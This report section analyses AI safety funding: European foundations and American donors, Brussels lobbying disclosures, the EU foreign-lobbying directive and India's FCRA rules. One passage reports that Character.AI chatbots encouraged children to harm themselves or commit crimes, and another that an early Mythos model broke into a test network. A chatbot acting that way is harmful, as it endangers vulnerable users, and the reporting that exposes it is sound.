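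The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* treats warnings of danger as a source of corporate power. Its example is Anthropic, whose valuation rose sharply while the company warned that its Mythos model could upend countries' economic and security systems. The fund is right that a company can profit from describing its product as powerful, but the description may still be true. The UK AI Security Institute reported that in April 2026 an early version of Mythos became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

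Social distance between donors also matters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. In 2023 the fund complained that a "flood of Silicon Valley money" into the movement had helped drive talk of existential risk. It found little contact between the new technology donors and older European foundations, with a few exceptions such as Luminate. It also objected that the new donors tended to control their foundations more directly, with fewer checks.

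The fund also worried that policymakers would mistake the views of the Future of Life Institute for those of civil society as a whole and hear less from groups that represent people affected by AI. A foundation that shares this view might see a grant to an AI safety group as help for the better-funded side. The argument has since appeared in the regulatory trade press, in MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*

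### Whether the foundations have the right priorities

European foundations pay groups to investigate harms that have already happened to identifiable people, and the groups have had some success. Civio, a Spanish newsroom, won a Supreme Court case on the transparency of a government algorithm. The European AI & Society Fund credits the Bureau of Investigative Journalism with prompting tighter restrictions at Character.AI, after the Bureau reported that the company's chatbots were encouraging children to harm themselves or commit crimes. A foundation can check results like these within a few years, but it would find it much harder to tell whether a grant had reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

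Specialist funders also have far more money for catastrophic risk. Manifund expects them to spend about $1.85 billion on AI safety in 2026. A foundation in Milan or Essen with €100,000 to spend would add very little to that total, but it could fund most of a small rights group's work on AI for a year. By this reasoning, foundations should leave catastrophic risk to donors who understand it and support groups those donors ignore.

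This reasoning works better for total funding than for individual groups in Europe. A group in Prague that needs a large donor besides Coefficient would naturally look to a European foundation. If the foundation considers the work too technical or too close to effective altruism, the group has to go back to American donors.

Europe's enforcement of its own rules also has a gap. Founders Pledge warns that legal powers without good tests produce "the appearance of safety rather than the substance". European foundations already pay groups to monitor the AI Act, so they could extend this work to the most capable models without fully adopting effective altruism's outlook.

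The Packard Foundation, an American funder, has done something similar. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants totaling $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries. Packard made the first grant, of $300,000, as a special initiative in 2025. The second, of $150,000 in core support, came in 2026 from its program on democracy, rights and governance, so a mandate to protect democracy can evidently include AI safety.

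More spending on AI would not necessarily close the gap. In 2023 a program manager at the MacArthur Foundation reported that American foundations' work on AI had hardly grown in recent years. MacArthur has since joined Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to make more than $500 million in new grants over five years. MacArthur describes the coalition's subjects as the arts, labor, democracy, education and security. Except perhaps for security, these are much closer to the European AI & Society Fund's priorities than to Coefficient's.

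The fund's survey suggests that even groups working on subjects funders favor struggle to raise money in Europe. The fund's grantees named 41 philanthropic funders but described their own finances as precarious, and many expected to cut or end their work on AI without another grant. They most wanted core funding for several years, because project grants left some hiring people on short contracts. Many also needed introductions to foundations that accept applications only by invitation.

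Within Europe, Germany has much more foundation money for this work than some other countries. Groups in Poland and Spain told the fund that many foundations did not cover their region, and that publishing mostly in Polish or Spanish made it hard to become known abroad. An AI safety group in Warsaw would have these problems in addition to working on an unfashionable subject.

### Macroscopic, Astralis and GTR

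Some European funders specialize in AI safety. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit in Basel, Switzerland, began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It had about $200 million in assets by July 2022, when it became Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*.

The nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures tries to prevent catastrophes caused by conflict or by malevolent people using AI, and also works on the welfare of AI systems (EA Forum, *Macroscopic Ventures*). Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists a budget of up to $100 million a year, but this covers investments as well as grants, and animal welfare as well as AI, so Manifund's estimate of $100 million for AI safety in 2026 may be too high. If so, the three European funders' share of expected giving is below the 11% calculated from Manifund's figures.

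Macroscopic has a Swiss address, but every recipient in this selection of its past grants is based outside continental Europe. In 2021 it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, and $3 million to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Other grants went to the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, a program at New York University and the Institute for Law & AI, an American nonprofit.

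Macroscopic also bought shares in Anthropic in two of its early funding rounds. If it still holds them, Anthropic's value affects how much Macroscopic can give. A group that wanted to criticize Anthropic might reasonably ask about the shares before accepting a grant.

The Astralis Foundation's president, Vilhelm Skoglund, also runs a family office, a firm that manages a wealthy family's money. According to Foresight Institute's *Vilhelm Skoglund*, he also chairs the board of the FROS Foundation, which supports work on AI and global health. These roles suggest where some of Astralis's money may come from, but they do not identify its donors.

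Astralis partnered with Macroscopic on its $10 million call for work on middle powers. The call was nearly as large as what 18 partners pledged to the European AI & Society Fund over 18 months. A single $2 million grant, at the upper end of the usual range, would pay for the hypothetical nonprofit for almost six years.

Astralis Foundation bases the call on a prediction that companies in the United States or China will build AI systems able to automate AI research, probably within a decade and possibly much sooner. It argues that other countries can still influence what happens. Some are essential to the chip supply chain, while others have large markets, skilled officials or the trust of both great powers. As evidence, it cites the EU's AI Act, the British model for AI safety institutes, and a research agenda that Singapore negotiated with scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere.

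The call sought projects in five areas:

- helping governments recognize what is at stake
- building up their countries' leverage
- using that leverage to make AI safer
- helping the great powers coordinate
- bringing more people into the field

Whether a funder should support groups outside the United States depends largely on its view of this leverage. If only decisions in Washington and a few companies matter, Coefficient's focus on American policy makes sense, and a policy group in Seoul can contribute little. If a chip supplier or a large market can impose conditions, the group in Seoul may be more useful than another one in Washington. The AI Act is good evidence that a large market can write binding rules, but weaker evidence that those rules will hold if AI companies or the American government strongly resist them.

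Astralis sought proposals about Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the EU as a whole. It was open to proposals about other countries, but India, Kenya and South Africa were not on its list, so a group in Nairobi would have had to argue that Kenya mattered before presenting its project.

Julian Hazell, who estimated how many people worldwide make AI safety grants, drafted the call with Oscar Delaney. Its six advisers include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Both are experts, but they also work with organizations that could benefit from the money. On Astralis's eight-week schedule, people who applied on the last day, October 23, could wait until December 18.

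Groups that missed the deadline have few other ways to reach European AI safety donors, since Astralis and Macroscopic are hard to approach without an invitation. GTR, the Berlin foundation of technology investor Jan Beckers, accepts applications at any time. It funds research on testing and understanding AI models and on global AI governance, so it suits a technical team better than a local course or campaign.

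### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, does most of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, which considers projects from many countries together. AI safety groups in Estonia have no formal advantage in applying for his money.

Many of the charities that formally receive Tallinn's grants are American. In 2025, for instance, Longview Philanthropy's $522,000 went to its American entity, and the grant for the ILINA Program in Kenya went through a charity in Berkeley. Tallinn has also given to a research fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Packard Foundation among the fund's other supporters.

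Tallinn's stated priorities include mandatory certification of data centers, limits on the speed of AI development and ways to switch systems off. A single international process is a sensible way to look for the best projects in these areas, and it has supported groups in Prague and Nairobi. But a local foundation might offer European groups things this process does not, such as staff who read their language and know their government.

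### Small donors and effective-giving organizations

People giving smaller amounts can use an effective-giving organization, which recommends charities or pools donations and chooses the recipients. Effektiv Spenden in Berlin does this for German donors, whose gifts are usually tax-deductible. It raises money for several causes, including global poverty and climate change, so only some of that money can go to AI safety.

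In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's public Emerging Challenges Fund, which covers AI and other sources of catastrophic risk, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each. This was less than 3% of the more than $60 million that Longview directed that year, so even a successful public fund provides far less money than a few wealthy clients do.

At that average, the invented nonprofit would need about 500 donors a year to cover its costs of €300,000. PauseAI would have needed 35 to raise the €21,000 for its volunteers' stipends. Small donations can keep a local campaign going, but they will rarely pay for a research team unless the group already has a large following.

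Donors to Longview's pooled fund do not have to investigate charities themselves, because Longview's grantmakers decide where the money goes. These grantmakers can respond to an urgent request within days, but a group in Cape Town or Warsaw still has to attract their attention and persuade them, even if some of the fund's donors live in its own city.

Lotteries can raise larger sums from the public. The Dutch Postcode Loterij gave €1 million to the European AI & Society Fund, about three-quarters of what Longview's 2,171 donors contributed in a year. The money will support the fund's existing community of rights, labor and environmental groups.

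## Scrutiny of foreign-funded policy work in Brussels

European foundations fund little work on catastrophic AI risk, so Brussels policy groups that work on it often have American donors. These groups can legally accept the money, but officials, journalists and opponents will want to know who the donors are. The EU Transparency Register, a public database of organizations that try to influence EU decisions, contains some of that information.

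### What the Transparency Register requires

The law does not require policy groups to register, but in practice they can hardly avoid it. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 European Commission officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists, and they must publish those meetings. Members of the European Parliament can still meet unregistered groups. Daniel Freund (2026), a Green member of the Parliament, complains that there are no effective sanctions to keep the register's data accurate.

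According to *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), the stricter rules largely explain why 4,112 organizations joined the register in 2025, compared with hundreds a year for most of the past decade. By April 2026 it had 17,269 entries, 27% of them for NGOs.

A nonprofit's entry in the EU Transparency Register lists its goals, the EU laws it hopes to influence and the number of people working on them. It also gives the nonprofit's total budget for the last financial year and names its largest contributors, with the amount each gave. The requirements are the same for American and European money. Since September 2021, nonprofits have not had to state what they spend on EU lobbying, but companies still have to.

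### What three groups have declared

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit in Boston, declared a budget of €1,990,992 for 2023. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of its entry from September 2024, lists five contributors that supplied 96% of the money.

| Contributor to The Future Society, 2023 | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% |
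| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% |
| Everything else | €69,992 | 4% |

The entry shows who made each payment but not always whose money it was. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation pays out money for many donors, so the €377,000 could have come from Coefficient's donors or from someone with no connection to them. A reader also cannot tell who owns DALHAP Investments from its name. Some of The Future Society's money came from the Future of Life Institute, which also lobbies on the AI Act.

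The Future Society had four staff members working on EU policy, the equivalent of two full-time jobs. It gave the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office. It had seven recorded meetings with senior Commission staff between August 2022 and June 2024. Five were about the AI Act, and only one of the seven took place in Brussels.

The Future of Life Institute has voluntarily disclosed its spending on EU advocacy, which nonprofits no longer have to report. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) quotes the institute's statement that it spent €446,619 in 2024, including salaries and the fees of a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. Six people did this work, equivalent to 3.25 full-time jobs. Open Philanthropy, Coefficient's predecessor, lists four general grants to the institute from 2017 to 2020 totaling $626,000, which makes it a fairly small past donor.

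On its *About us* page on the AI Act, the institute says it works closely with leading AI developers when preparing its policy positions, which a list of donors would not show. The institute is also subject to more than one register. In its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026), it declares that it lobbies only in its own interest, both directly and through firms it hires.

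The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that studies advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions, gets most of its income from two Dutch foundations. It therefore avoids questions about American influence, but it would be in serious trouble if either foundation stopped funding it. In its annual form as a Dutch charity, it reported income of €3.73 million in 2024, up from €2.66 million the year before (Center for Future Generations, 2024). Its spending rose much faster, from €1.96 million to €4.80 million, leaving a deficit of about €1.07 million.

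### AI companies' lobbying budgets

The register makes it easy to compare these groups with AI companies, but the comparison can mislead. Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* warns that companies report what they spend on EU lobbying, while nonprofits report their total budgets worldwide. The Future Society's €2 million is a fifth the size of Meta's lobbying budget, but it paid for all of the group's work everywhere. The Future of Life Institute's €446,619 is a much better basis for comparison.

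| Organization | Declared yearly spending on EU lobbying | Multiple of the institute's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least €10 million | 22 |
| Amazon | €9 million | 20 |
| Apple | €8 million | 18 |
| Microsoft | €7 million | 16 |
| Google | €4.5 million | 10 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | €0.45 million | 1 |

The Google figure comes from *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026), and the other company figures come from *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (LobbyControl, 2026). The 23 technology companies and associations that each spend at least €1 million declare a combined €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reported an earlier count that included smaller spenders and put the technology industry's total at €151 million.

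Much of this spending has little to do with AI safety, because the companies also lobby on privacy, competition, online content and permits for data centers. The declarations are not fully reliable. LobbyControl suspects some large companies of underreporting and found at least 16 entries that seemed implausibly high.

Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the newer arrivals in Brussels adding to the industry's spending. They already have good access, and Kitson lists both among the seven American companies with the most Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026.

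AI companies' lobbying budgets in Washington give some idea of what they can afford. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million on US federal lobbying from April to June 2026, and OpenAI $1.2 million. At $1.15 to the euro, Anthropic spent nearly four times as much in those three months as the Future of Life Institute spent on the EU in a year. But AI companies do not all want the same laws. Rojas (2026), in *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic*, describes Anthropic as promoting safety and tighter regulation in Washington, while OpenAI has pushed to stop US states from passing their own AI laws.

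### Press coverage of AI safety groups

The Future of Life Institute had a small budget, but according to a Politico article summarized by NEWS.am, it influenced some of the most controversial parts of the AI Act, prevailing over Google and Microsoft. Most people agreed that it had been effective, but some worried that it was drawing attention to unlikely threats and away from more pressing ones.

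The article described the institute as a lobbying group backed by Elon Musk and linked to a controversial ideology popular among technology billionaires. MLex's headline about effective altruism and the enforcement of the AI Act raised a similar suspicion. In both cases the concern was more that rich donors with unusual beliefs were funding policy work than that the money was American. A group that publishes every grant it receives can still face this criticism, because critical journalists can use the list of donors to support it.

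Suspicion of foreign funding is reasonable as a starting point, but it does not show whether the group is wrong. The institute's opponents on the AI Act also had wealthy American backers, as well as a commercial interest in the result. Nor does a list of donors show whether their money changes a group's positions.

### American money in Brussels think tanks

Two larger inquiries have looked at American funding for all kinds of policy research. In October 2025 the investigative news outlet Follow the Money published *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking*, by Salsabil Fayed, Alistair Keepe and Ada Homolova. The reporters added up the funding of influential think tanks in Brussels and calculated that a third of it was American.

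The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group for fairer lobbying, reports that of about €350 million in total funding, at least €115 million came from American sources, including philanthropies and companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta supplied more than €7 million in 2023, about 6% of the American money.

Follow the Money's total depends heavily on which organizations count as Brussels think tanks. In April 2026 the French government's High Commission for Strategy and Planning published a study in *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum 2026). Blum objects that large American institutions account for much of the total. Some of them, such as the Carnegie Endowment, have a Brussels office, but others, such as the Atlantic Council, have no permanent presence there. An American donor who supports an American think tank's general work is not necessarily trying to influence the EU.

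Blum used annual reports and the Transparency Register to study 21 Brussels-based institutes with budgets above €500,000. In 2024, they received at least €4 million from American sources and at least €1 million from French ones. Google alone gave about €1 million. Blum counted only individual contributions that the documents confirmed, and many institutes do not publish amounts, so the real figures could be much higher.

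| | Follow the Money | French High Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the data | 2023 | 2024 |
| Organizations | Influential think tanks, including American ones | 21 institutes based in Brussels |
| American money | At least €115 million | At least €4 million |
| Main weakness | Includes American institutions' wider work | Misses contributions without published amounts |

Neither study is mainly about AI safety. Of the three groups above, only the Centre for Future Generations is in Blum's sample, and its main donors are Dutch. The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute are excluded because their headquarters are elsewhere. Even if Follow the Money had counted The Future Society's entire 2023 budget, that budget would have made up less than 0.6% of the €350 million.

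In an analysis of how think tanks depend on donors, Blum scores each institute from 0 to 1 on how many funders it has and how many types of funder they represent. Bruegel, an economics think tank with 60 funders of five types, scores 1. The Centre for Future Generations, with three funders of one type, scores 0.017. The Future Society's list of five large contributors would also look narrow by this measure.

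Blum does not claim that donors dictate conclusions. Researchers often approach foundations with projects they have chosen themselves, but subjects that are easier to fund will get more attention overall. The paper recommends that France press Belgium and the EU for fuller disclosure and discuss changes to the rules on funding from outside Europe.

There is also concern in Brussels that American donors will leave. The Open Society Foundations' spending in Europe and Central Asia was set to fall from $209 million in 2022 to $83 million in 2024. In *Europe's Digital Sovereignty Has a Funding Gap*, Scott and Woods (2026) point out that the EU relies on evidence from outside groups to enforce its digital rules, and that those groups rely on American funding. They want the EU to pay for more of this work itself. If it does not, a rule that drives away American donors could leave the Commission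 with less independent evidence about American companies.

### The proposed directive on foreign lobbying

In December 2023, after a scandal in which Qatar allegedly tried to buy influence in the European Parliament, the Commission proposed a directive on lobbying for countries outside the EU. Each member state would keep a register of organizations that lobby for foreign governments, and the public could see which country was paying, how much and for what purpose.

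The European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025) summarizes the version of the lobbying transparency directive that Parliament adopted on November 27, 2025, by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions. That version defines lobbying broadly, as any activity that aims to influence policy, law or public decisions in the EU. Meetings, conferences, consultations, advertising, policy papers, surveys and open letters can all count. The directive could apply to companies, nonprofits, think tanks and individual researchers.

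But the organization must also be doing this work for a "third country sponsor". The sponsor can be a foreign government, or a public or private body whose actions are attributable to one, for example because the government controls it or has decisive influence over it.

The work must also be an economic service. Under the EU treaties, a service is normally something one party provides to another for payment. *A Better Version of a Bad Law* (Power, 2025) explains that the committee's compromise covers lobbying under contract and excludes grants. A fee for arranging meetings with officials would count as payment, but general support for a nonprofit that sometimes meets officials would not.

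Members of the Parliament wanted this limit to make clear that the directive was about lobbying services and to avoid a climate of distrust that would discourage foreign donors. To reduce paperwork, the draft by Adina Vălean, the center-right member in charge of the file, also dropped the requirement to disclose unrelated funding, according to the European Parliament's research service.

An organization that has to register would do so before it starts lobbying, and would receive a European identification number. It would also keep records such as contracts and important correspondence. Authorities would have to warn an organization before punishing it, and could suspend or withdraw its registration after serious or repeated violations.

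None of this is law yet. The Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a common text and then formally adopt it. BILL's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation*, a page on a legislation-tracking site, still listed the directive as under negotiation on June 4, 2026. If it passes, each country will have to write it into national law.

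### Would a group with an American grant have to register?

Suppose the hypothetical nonprofit works in Brussels and receives €300,000 in core funding from a private US foundation. Its staff meet officials and publish papers on the AI Act to influence EU policy. Under the Parliament's text, the nonprofit would not have to register, because the foundation is not a government, nothing suggests that the US government controls it, and the money is a grant rather than a fee for lobbying.

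The US ban on earmarking such grants for lobbying supports this reading. But the American definition of lobbying is narrower than the European one, so the grant can pay for an analysis of a draft law that might count in Brussels as an attempt to influence policy.

Other kinds of income could give a different answer.

| Invented source of income | Is a foreign government behind it? | Does it pay for lobbying? | Register under the Parliament's text? |
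|---|---|---|---|
| Core grant from a private US foundation | No | No | No |
| Grant from the same foundation for policy papers on the AI Act | No | Partly | No |
| Contract with the British government to test AI models | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Core grant from the US State Department | Yes | Not directly | Probably not |
| State Department contract to campaign against the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

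SaferAI, which is in Paris, has sold work to the British government, and researchers in Tübingen have a grant from the UK AI Security Institute. Both count as third-country funding because Britain has left the EU. Foreign government funding does not turn model tests or research into lobbying. It is less clear whether meetings with EU officials would count as lobbying if a group used such a contract to pay for them.

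The State Department grant shows a weakness in the exemption. DeSmog's *Trump Accused of Trying to ‘Divide and Destabilise’ Europe* describes a reported American plan to fund European think tanks and charities that share President Trump's agenda, with a focus on blocking regulation of US social media platforms. If the money arrived as general grants, the recipients might not have to register, even though the donor would be a foreign government with a clear political aim. Negotiators could close this gap by covering government grants but not private ones. Groups funded by ordinary foundations would still be outside the directive, but it could apply to some publicly funded research groups.

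### Disclosure and the fear of "foreign agent" labels

The first argument for disclosure is that national laws have gaps. *The EU's struggle to defend democracy from foreign interference* (Quaritsch, 2025) reports that nine EU countries, including the Netherlands and Sweden, had no mandatory lobbying rules in 2025. A government that wants to shape an EU law can target whichever member state is easiest to influence. In a Eurobarometer survey, 81% of EU citizens considered covert foreign interference a serious problem. A common register would also let researchers track a foreign sponsor across countries.

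AI safety groups have their own reasons to disclose their donors. A group that asks AI companies to be open about their models will find it awkward to hide who funds it. Disclosure is also easy for a group with few funders. The Future Society, for example, listed almost its entire budget in five lines.

Civil society groups mostly object to singling out foreign money. The governments of Russia and Georgia obstruct the work of foreign-funded groups with "foreign agent" laws that impose strict labels and reporting duties. Civil Society Europe fears that an EU register would create a milder version of the same stigma and deter donors or partners. It wanted the Commission to either withdraw the proposal or extend it to all lobbying services, whoever pays for them.

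It also complains that the Parliament's text does not clearly explain how to tell a service from other activity or which kinds of civil society work are exempt. The Parliament set minimum rules instead of a fixed common standard, so a hostile government could add stricter requirements and present them as European policy. Groups and lawmakers disagree about how much the written safeguards would help in a country where the courts and supervisors are not independent.

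Covering all lobbying would remove the stigma, but it would make the law far broader. The Commission estimates that its original proposal would cover between 712 and 1,068 organizations, and that about 3.5 million do some kind of lobbying in the EU. Most of the 3.5 million are civil society groups, and many have no staff to spare for more paperwork.

A register limited to non-EU countries would also have missed one of the best-known recent cases. MCC Brussels, a hard-right think tank that has since collapsed, received €6 million a year from a foundation close to the government of Hungary, which is in the EU. *Orban's Favourite EU Think Tank is Back in Brussels* (Grostern and Carlile, 2026) reports that a successor with the same staff appeared in September 2026, and asks who is paying for it. The directive would reveal the funder only if the new group were lobbying for a government outside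 the EU.

Quaritsch doubts that the directive would stop much hostile interference, because governments that bribe politicians or use shell companies would not register. The directive would probably have little effect on an AI safety group with private American grants. The group would not appear on the new register, but it might need legal advice to confirm that, and opponents could still call it a foreign agent.

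Some countries have acted before the EU. HATVP's *Entry into force of the framework for regulating foreign influence in France* describes a French register that opened on October 1, 2025. It covers people who act for a non-EU government, a company that such a government controls or mostly finances, or a non-EU political party. A Paris group with a grant from an independent American foundation should fall outside these categories. If it lobbied for a foreign government, it would have to declare its contacts with French officials and its attempts to influence public opinion.

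## India's foreign contribution law and similar laws elsewhere

Under India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), a nonprofit needs the government's permission to accept a foreign grant and commits an offense if it takes the money without permission. A French nonprofit, by contrast, can accept an American grant without asking its government first. The FCRA applies to hospitals and churches as well as research groups. It is probably the main reason some AI safety funders do not send money to India.

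### How the FCRA works

*The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (India Code, official text with amendments up to July 2026) covers individuals and organizations that accept foreign contributions for a cultural, economic, educational, religious or social program. Foreign sources include governments, companies, foundations and citizens of other countries, but not the World Bank or United Nations agencies.

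Whether a donation counts as foreign depends more on the donor's citizenship than on where they live. ICNL's *India’s Foreign Contribution Regulation Act (FCRA) 2010* explains that a gift from an Indian citizen abroad does not count as foreign. An Indian engineer in San Francisco who has become an American citizen is a foreign source, even when giving rupees from an Indian bank account.

Organizations can receive foreign funds through registration or prior permission. Registration lasts five years and is open to organizations that have operated for at least three years, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), a government guide. A newer group can apply for prior permission, which covers one grant from one donor for a stated purpose. The home ministry ordinarily decides within 90 days and must tell the applicant why if it takes longer.

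Suppose a registered nonprofit in Bengaluru wins a $200,000 grant from an American foundation, worth 18 million rupees at 90 to the dollar.

1. The foundation pays the money into the group's designated account at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi. The group can then move it to other accounts, but it cannot add Indian donations to its FCRA accounts.
2. The group spends the grant on the purpose for which it received it. It needs government approval to spend more than 20%, or 3.6 million rupees, on administration.
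3. Each year it files audited accounts that name its foreign donors and the amount each gave.
4. It applies to renew its registration in the six months before the certificate expires.

Parliament cut the limit on administrative spending from 50% to 20% in 2020. The hypothetical European nonprofit spends 20% of its budget on non-salary costs, so it would just meet the limit if all of those costs and no salaries counted as administration. The limit matters most for core funding, because a project grant from Coefficient allows indirect costs of at most 15% of direct costs, or about 13% of the total.

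The government can suspend a certificate for up to 360 days while it considers cancellation. During that time, the group normally cannot receive foreign money, and it needs approval to spend what it already has. The government can cancel a certificate for false statements, violations or two years of inactivity, or if it considers cancellation necessary in the public interest. The group has a right to a hearing. After cancellation, it cannot apply again for three years, and a public authority takes over its remaining foreign money and anything it bought with foreign money.

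Sriram (2026), in *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026*, a brief for the nonprofit PRS Legislative Research, counts 14,449 active certificates (about 28% of the total), 22,498 cancelled ones and 15,212 deemed expired. The brief dates these figures July 15, 2026, although its footnote gives an access date of May 6. The count does not separate groups that broke the law from those that had stopped operating, so it is a poor measure of how harshly the government treats active organizations.

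### The ban on passing money on

Since 2020, a group that receives foreign money under the FCRA cannot transfer it to anyone else. Before that, it could pass it to another group that had registration or prior permission. Outlook Business, citing media reports based on government sources, explains that officials found long chains of grants hard to track.

The ban makes regranting almost impossible. Suppose an American foundation wants to give $5,000 each to ten new study groups in Indian cities. In most countries, it could give $50,000 to a local organization that knows the organizers to distribute among them. A registered Indian organization could accept the money but could not pass any of it on, even to a study group that is also registered.

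A study group without permission could not accept the money anyway, because under the Act a foreign contribution remains foreign however many people pass it along. The foundation would have to pay all ten groups directly, and each would need registration or prior permission to receive its $5,000.

Giving the money to individuals does not avoid the need for permission. In an example from ICNL, an American sends $1,000 to a friend in India to help teach mathematics in a Mumbai slum, and the friend needs permission to accept it. By the same reasoning, a student in Delhi would need permission to accept a small foreign grant to run an AI safety course.

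The same ban limits fiscal sponsorship, because an Indian charity cannot accept a foreign grant and forward it to a separate organization. The charity could probably make the project part of itself, employ the organizers and pay the bills, because it would then be spending the money on its own work. But it could lose its registration if the project made a mistake, which is a large risk to take for a $5,000 course. Using an American sponsor doesn't avoid the restrictions, because its payments to an Indian group are also foreign contributions.

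### The Centre for Policy Research

The best-documented case close to AI policy work is the Centre for Policy Research, a think tank in New Delhi. The home ministry suspended its registration on February 27, 2023, according to The Hindu, and the think tank received a cancellation order on January 10, 2024. Newslaundry's *Year after suspension of licence, Modi govt cancels CPR’s FCRA registration* (2024) reports that the suspension froze more than 220 million rupees (about $2.4 million) of its foreign funds.

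The ministry accused the think tank of spending foreign money on work outside its stated aims. It also objected to the think tank's reports, calling them "current affairs programmes". The Act bars foreign funding for organizations that produce or broadcast news or current affairs programs electronically. NDTV, citing unnamed sources, reported that investigators had found irregularities in the think tank's accounts and foreign funding for "undesirable purposes".

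The Centre for Policy Research called the decision "incomprehensible and disproportionate". It said the ministry had challenged the basis of how a research institution works by treating policy reports on its website as current affairs programming. The Centre said the ministry's actions had severely damaged its ability to function and promised to seek legal recourse, in a statement quoted in Udayavani's *Govt cancels FCRA registration of Centre for Policy Research* (2024).

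Outsiders can assess the objection to the reports more easily than the financial allegations, which come from unnamed sources. The objection should also worry AI policy groups more, because almost all of them publish analysis online, and a paper on a draft AI law is as closely tied to current affairs as most think tank reports. A technical group that publishes the results of model tests is probably at less risk.

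### The rules of June 2026

The home ministry tightened the system on June 22, 2026, without waiting for Parliament. *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (Sriram, 2026) describes most of the changes below. The government's guide describes the requirement to name the original donor, and New Kerala's *Centre notifies mendments to FCRA rules, tightens compliance and expands activity scope* (2026) describes the rule on installments.

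| New rule | What it could mean for an AI safety group |
|---|---|
| Choose from 105 permitted purposes | It must present its work as a listed activity, most plausibly research or education |
| Name the states where it will work | A Bengaluru group needs approval before it starts a course in Delhi |
| Use at least 1 million rupees of foreign money in two years to qualify for renewal | A volunteer group with small grants may lose its registration |
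| Have no foreign nationals in key positions, except people of Indian origin or where the government allows it | An American or British co-founder usually cannot sit on the board |
| Spend 75% of an installment before receiving the next | It cannot build up a large reserve from the grant |
| Name the original foreign donor | It must identify the donor behind a payment from an intermediary |

The minimum of 1 million rupees is about $11,100. In its unsuccessful Manifund appeal, AI Safety India asked for at least $6,710, or about 604,000 rupees. If that had been its only foreign income in two years, it could not have renewed a registration. The appeal's larger budget of $34,210 would have been enough. The government says the minimum prevents inactive organizations from keeping certificates, but it could also exclude active groups that spend very little.

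The rule on installments would shorten a group's runway. Suppose a donor pays 12 million rupees in two equal installments to a group that spends 1 million a month. The group would have to spend 4.5 million of the first 6 million, over four and a half months, before it could receive the second installment. It would then have six weeks of money left, so a longer delay at the bank or the donor could leave it unable to pay salaries.

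Groups that are already registered do not have to apply again, but they must declare their purposes and states within a year. EU SEE's *Amendment to Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act takes effect* gives the deadline as just before June 21, 2027. Sriram questions whether the ministry had the power to make some of these changes. The Act names only five broad fields of work and does not limit groups to particular states, and India's Supreme Court has held that a ministry's rules cannot change the scope of the law that authorizes them.

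### The Amendment Bill

India's government introduced the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on March 25, 2026. If an organization's registration ended, a new Designated Authority would take over its foreign money and the assets it bought with that money. Current law already allows a takeover after the government cancels a registration or the organization surrenders it. The Bill would extend this to registrations that expire or that the government refuses to renew.

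The authority would hold the assets provisionally. If the organization regained its registration within a set period, it would get them back. Otherwise the authority would keep them permanently for public use, transfer them to a government body or sell them. It could also take an asset bought only partly with foreign money. The organization would have to apply for the return of any part it could trace to Indian funds.

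Sriram gives an example of how the Bill and the new rules could work together. A charity uses 2 million rupees of foreign money to build a village library, then 400,000 a year to run it. After construction, it spends only 800,000 rupees of foreign money every two years, which is too little to renew its registration. It could therefore lose the library, even if Indian donors were willing to pay the running costs.

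The Bill covers unspent money as well as buildings, so an AI safety group whose renewal failed could lose its reserves and any servers it had bought with foreign grants. It would have less to lose than a hospital or school because it owns little property. The rule would not apply to equipment bought under prior permission, which does not need renewing, so a new group that needs a single large purchase might prefer that route.

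The government argues that the Bill fills a practical gap. The Press Information Bureau reports that state authorities have struggled to manage the assets they already take over, and that current law could leave them holding those assets indefinitely. The Bill would also cut the maximum prison sentence for violations from five years to one. *FCRA Bill 2026 seeks balance between security and foreign funding* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the home ministry describes the FCRA as a system of disclosure and points to the thousands of groups that still receive foreign money. In 2024–25, about 16,200 registered associations received roughly 230 billion rupees ($2.6 billion).

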